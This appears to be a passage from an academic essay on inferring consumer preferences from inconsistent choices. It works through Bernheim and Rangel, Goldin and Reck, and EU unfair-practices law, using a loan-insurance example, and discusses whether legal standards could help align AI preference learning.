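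The rule needs a way to tell when two choices are between the same options. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but should not count in evaluating the result. Examples include the timing of the choice, how a seller presents information, and which option is the default. If every such feature were part of the option, each option would occur in only one situation and past choices would offer almost no guidance. The designer who gave the policy one utility at the signing and another a week later ran into this problem.

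To decide whether a feature is part of the option or an ancillary condition, one can imagine somebody else choosing for the borrower. The premium and the cover would stay the same, so they are part of the option. The clerk's manner and the two contracts on the desk would affect only the person choosing, so they are ancillary conditions. Bernheim and Rangel admit that people may draw this line differently in less obvious cases.

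Some conflicts between a person's choices disappear if there is a good reason to ignore one of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest setting aside choices made when a person misperceives his options. In one of their examples, someone picks x when he hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If he received the written part in a dark room, the choice of x is the better guide to what he wants. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that are not suspect.

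A borrower who believes the insurance is compulsory fits this definition closely. She thinks her only options are the loan with the policy or no loan, although she could also take the loan without the policy. If she would decline the policy once she knew this, her acceptance was a mistake. The definition fits less well if she knows the policy is optional and still responds to the way the clerk presents it, because then she is not wrong about her options.

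Evidence that a situation is suspect has to come from outside the choices, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. Bernheim and Rangel mention evidence from psychology, neuroscience and simple tests of what a person knew. A lender or an authority could ask borrowers as they leave whether they thought the policy was compulsory. Their answers would be close to the evidence that *Compass Banca* requires of an authority that relies on a bias.

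Simply asking the borrower which of her decisions she would rather keep does not solve the problem, because her answer would be another choice, made at a particular time and in response to a particular question. Compass Banca's offer to telephone customers after a week has this weakness. Going by her most frequent choice does not work either. Bernheim and Rangel object that people may decide best in a rare situation, for example when someone finally explains the options clearly. The same objection applies to the Boltzmann model, which treats the more frequent choice as the better one.

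For some people, such as those with dementia, nearly every choice may be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel would then use the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. In the example, the 20 per cent acceptance rate among the other borrowers would be an obvious substitute for the 90 per cent. But the insurance has to be similarly useful to both groups. If people with memory problems are also ill more often, the choices of healthy borrowers may understate how useful the insurance is to them.

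### What inconsistent choices still reveal

Each borrower in the example received one offer, so nobody knows which of them would have answered differently at another time. In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) show how much one can still infer about what such people want. They use the term "frame" for the arbitrary feature that affects choices, which here is the timing of the offer.

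Goldin and Reck assume that the timing does not change what borrowers want, that chance or something equivalent determines who gets which offer, and that a person who would give the same answer both times really wants what she chooses. They also assume that the frame pushes everyone in the same direction. For the loan, this means that nobody would decline at the signing but accept a week later. The two acceptance rates then determine the size of each group:

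| | Would accept a week later | Would decline a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept at the signing | 20% | 50% |
| Would decline at the signing | 0% | 30% |

Of the 100 borrowers, 50 would answer consistently, and 20 of those 50 (40 per cent) want the policy. The other 50 would accept or decline depending on the timing, so one cannot tell from their choices alone whether they want it. The share of all borrowers who want the policy could therefore be anywhere from 20 per cent, if none of the inconsistent borrowers want it, to 70 per cent, if all of them do.

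The range is much wider if some borrowers react to the timing in the opposite way. One can then say only that at most 40 per cent of the consistent borrowers want the policy, and that the share among all borrowers is between 0 and 90 per cent.

A legal finding of distortion therefore does not establish what people want. The offer at the signing changed the decisions of the 50 per cent in the upper right of the table, and a court might prohibit the offer for that reason. But the same figures are compatible with a clear majority of borrowers wanting the policy. Recital 14 of the UCPD refers to an "informed and thus efficient choice", which assumes that informed consumers choose well. If many of the borrowers who declined a week later were merely putting off a decision, the later choices are not a reliable guide to what borrowers want either.

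Goldin and Reck studied employees whose company either enrolled them in a pension plan unless they opted out, or left them out unless they joined. The employees most sensitive to the default were also more likely to want the pension, so the preferences of consistent choosers were a poor guide to those of everyone else. If borrowers are similar, more than 40 per cent of them may want the insurance. The share could also be below 40 per cent, because a complicated offer may more easily confuse people who dislike insurance.

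One way to narrow the range is to compare inconsistent borrowers with consistent ones who resemble them, for example in age and education. Another is to vary how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest an experiment in which some participants memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. A lender could randomly give some borrowers longer appointments. If this makes more people's answers independent of the timing, the change in the figures shows what those additional people want.

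The method reveals less about what borrowers want when a sales practice affects their choices more strongly, so it reveals very little about the vulnerable borrowers. Of these, 90 per cent accept by telephone and 20 per cent by letter, so only 30 per cent choose consistently, and the share who want the policy could be anywhere from 20 to 90 per cent.

Goldin and Reck similarly object that Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives no information about people who choose inconsistently unless there is a situation in which everybody chooses well. But Goldin and Reck's own method cannot detect a mistake that people make in every frame. If borrowers overestimate their risk of illness both at the signing and a week later, the method counts those who accept the policy both times as wanting it.

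### Using legal standards to train AI

Some researchers want AI developers to make more use of the law. Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) proposed an approach to aligning AI with humans that draws on legal informatics, the use of computing in law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a field of research into designing AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. The field aims to specify how a system should behave and to find technical ways to make it do so. The paper presents this work as an addition to other approaches.

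The average-consumer standard could be useful for an AI system that sells things. A chatbot that followed it would not make insurance look compulsory, whatever its sales target. The developer would not need to know how much any customer values the policy, because the standard would limit the chatbot's methods of persuasion.

Court decisions could help a preference-learning system identify suspect choices. If a court had found a lender's joint offer misleading, a developer could give less weight to purchases made under it, much as Bernheim and Rangel recommend. Courts decide too few cases to cover most choices in a large dataset, so the developer would need a way to extend the courts' judgments to new practices.

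Language models might do this if they can judge what is reasonable. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tested them in simulated experiments that varied the facts of a case. When judging negligence, the models, like human participants, gave more weight to social conformity than to costs and benefits. They were better at identifying which factors matter to ordinary people than at estimating how much each one matters, and their numerical judgments exaggerated some effects and understated others. The paper suggests that judges could use such simulations to check their intuitions before deciding what "ordinary consumers" would understand.

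In the loan example, a model with this weakness might detect that the timing matters but get the size of the effect wrong. Suppose it estimated the effect of the signing at 1.12, half the true value of 2.23. It would then predict that 43 per cent of borrowers accept at the signing, when the true figure is 70 per cent. A judge who relied on this prediction might conclude that the average consumer declines the policy whether or not it is offered at the signing. The strength of the effect is decisive under *Compass Banca*, and the models seem to estimate it less well.

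Judging conduct also differs from predicting understanding. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which examines how chatbots answer questions about legal reasonableness, notes that the reasonableness standard most typically applies to defendants, who have to take reasonable care not to injure others, whereas the average consumer is usually the person the law protects. A model may give good answers about how carefully a driver should drive but still predict poorly how a tired borrower reads two contracts. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also cites scholars who suspect that this seemingly objective standard favours one kind of behaviour and ignores others. This is a particular risk for the vulnerable tenth, because a simulated reasonable borrower would hang up.

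#### A standard shaped by trade

One objection to using the average-consumer standard is that it was designed partly to serve the internal market, not only to describe or protect consumers. Article 1 of the UCPD lists the proper functioning of the internal market as an aim alongside a high level of consumer protection. According to recital 4, differing national rules made it more expensive for businesses to advertise and sell across borders. The standard came from earlier disputes over free trade.

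This is a strong objection to copying the level of care that courts expect. Courts may be justified in presuming that jam buyers read the label, to avoid obstructing trade, but that is no reason to believe that a particular buyer read it or wanted pectin. A learner with this presumption built in would wrongly treat it as a fact about the buyer.

The objection is much weaker against the comparison at the centre of the test, because whether borrowers would have decided differently without a practice does not depend on anyone's view of free trade. AI developers are not neutral either. It is convenient for an online shop to assume that its customers rarely make mistakes, because it can then treat every sale as proof of satisfaction.

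#### Rulings that differ between courts

A second difficulty is that courts in different countries may disagree about the same practice, as Hinrichs and De Hert predict. If three of five national courts found the same loan offer unfair, a Bradley–Terry-style learner would turn their votes into a score of ln(3/2) = 0.41 in favour of unfairness. A developer could easily mistake this measure of disagreement among judges for the strength of the distortion.

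Some of this variation is useful. A word can mislead people in one language and not in another, and a developer can allow for this by recording the country. Allowing for courts that demand different amounts of proof from the same evidence is harder. Even a single ruling may not supply a simple label. According to the summary of *Compass Banca* in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), offering a loan together with unrelated insurance is not always unfair, so a model trained on the outcome without the circumstances would learn the wrong rule.

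A developer could respond by training on the courts' reasons instead of their verdicts. The reasons show which facts the judges considered important, such as the complexity of the contracts or the borrower's need for money, and language models seem better at identifying relevant factors than at weighing them. But someone would still have to decide how much each factor should count.

#### Mistakes that no trader caused

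For a preference learner, the most serious objection to the legal test is that it covers only distortions caused by a trader's practice. Suppose one of the borrowers who accepted a week later has forgotten that she already has the same cover through her employer. The lender explained everything clearly and gave her time to think. No court would find a distortion, but she has still bought cover she does not want.

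If a developer used the legal test as a complete model of error, every choice not influenced by an unfair practice would count as a true preference. The 20 per cent who bought the policy a week later would all be counted as wanting it. Goldin and Reck's method has a similar limit, but they state it as an assumption that may be false. The Boltzmann model does allow for the forgetful borrower, but it treats her purchase as random noise.

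The law has good reasons for this gap. If courts banned sales whenever buyers made mistakes of their own, traders could not know in advance which contracts were safe, and consumers would lose some freedom to decide for themselves. These reasons do not apply in the same way to an AI assistant that works for the borrower. It can tell her that she already has the cover and leave the decision to her, and the lender loses only a sale that she would probably have regretted.
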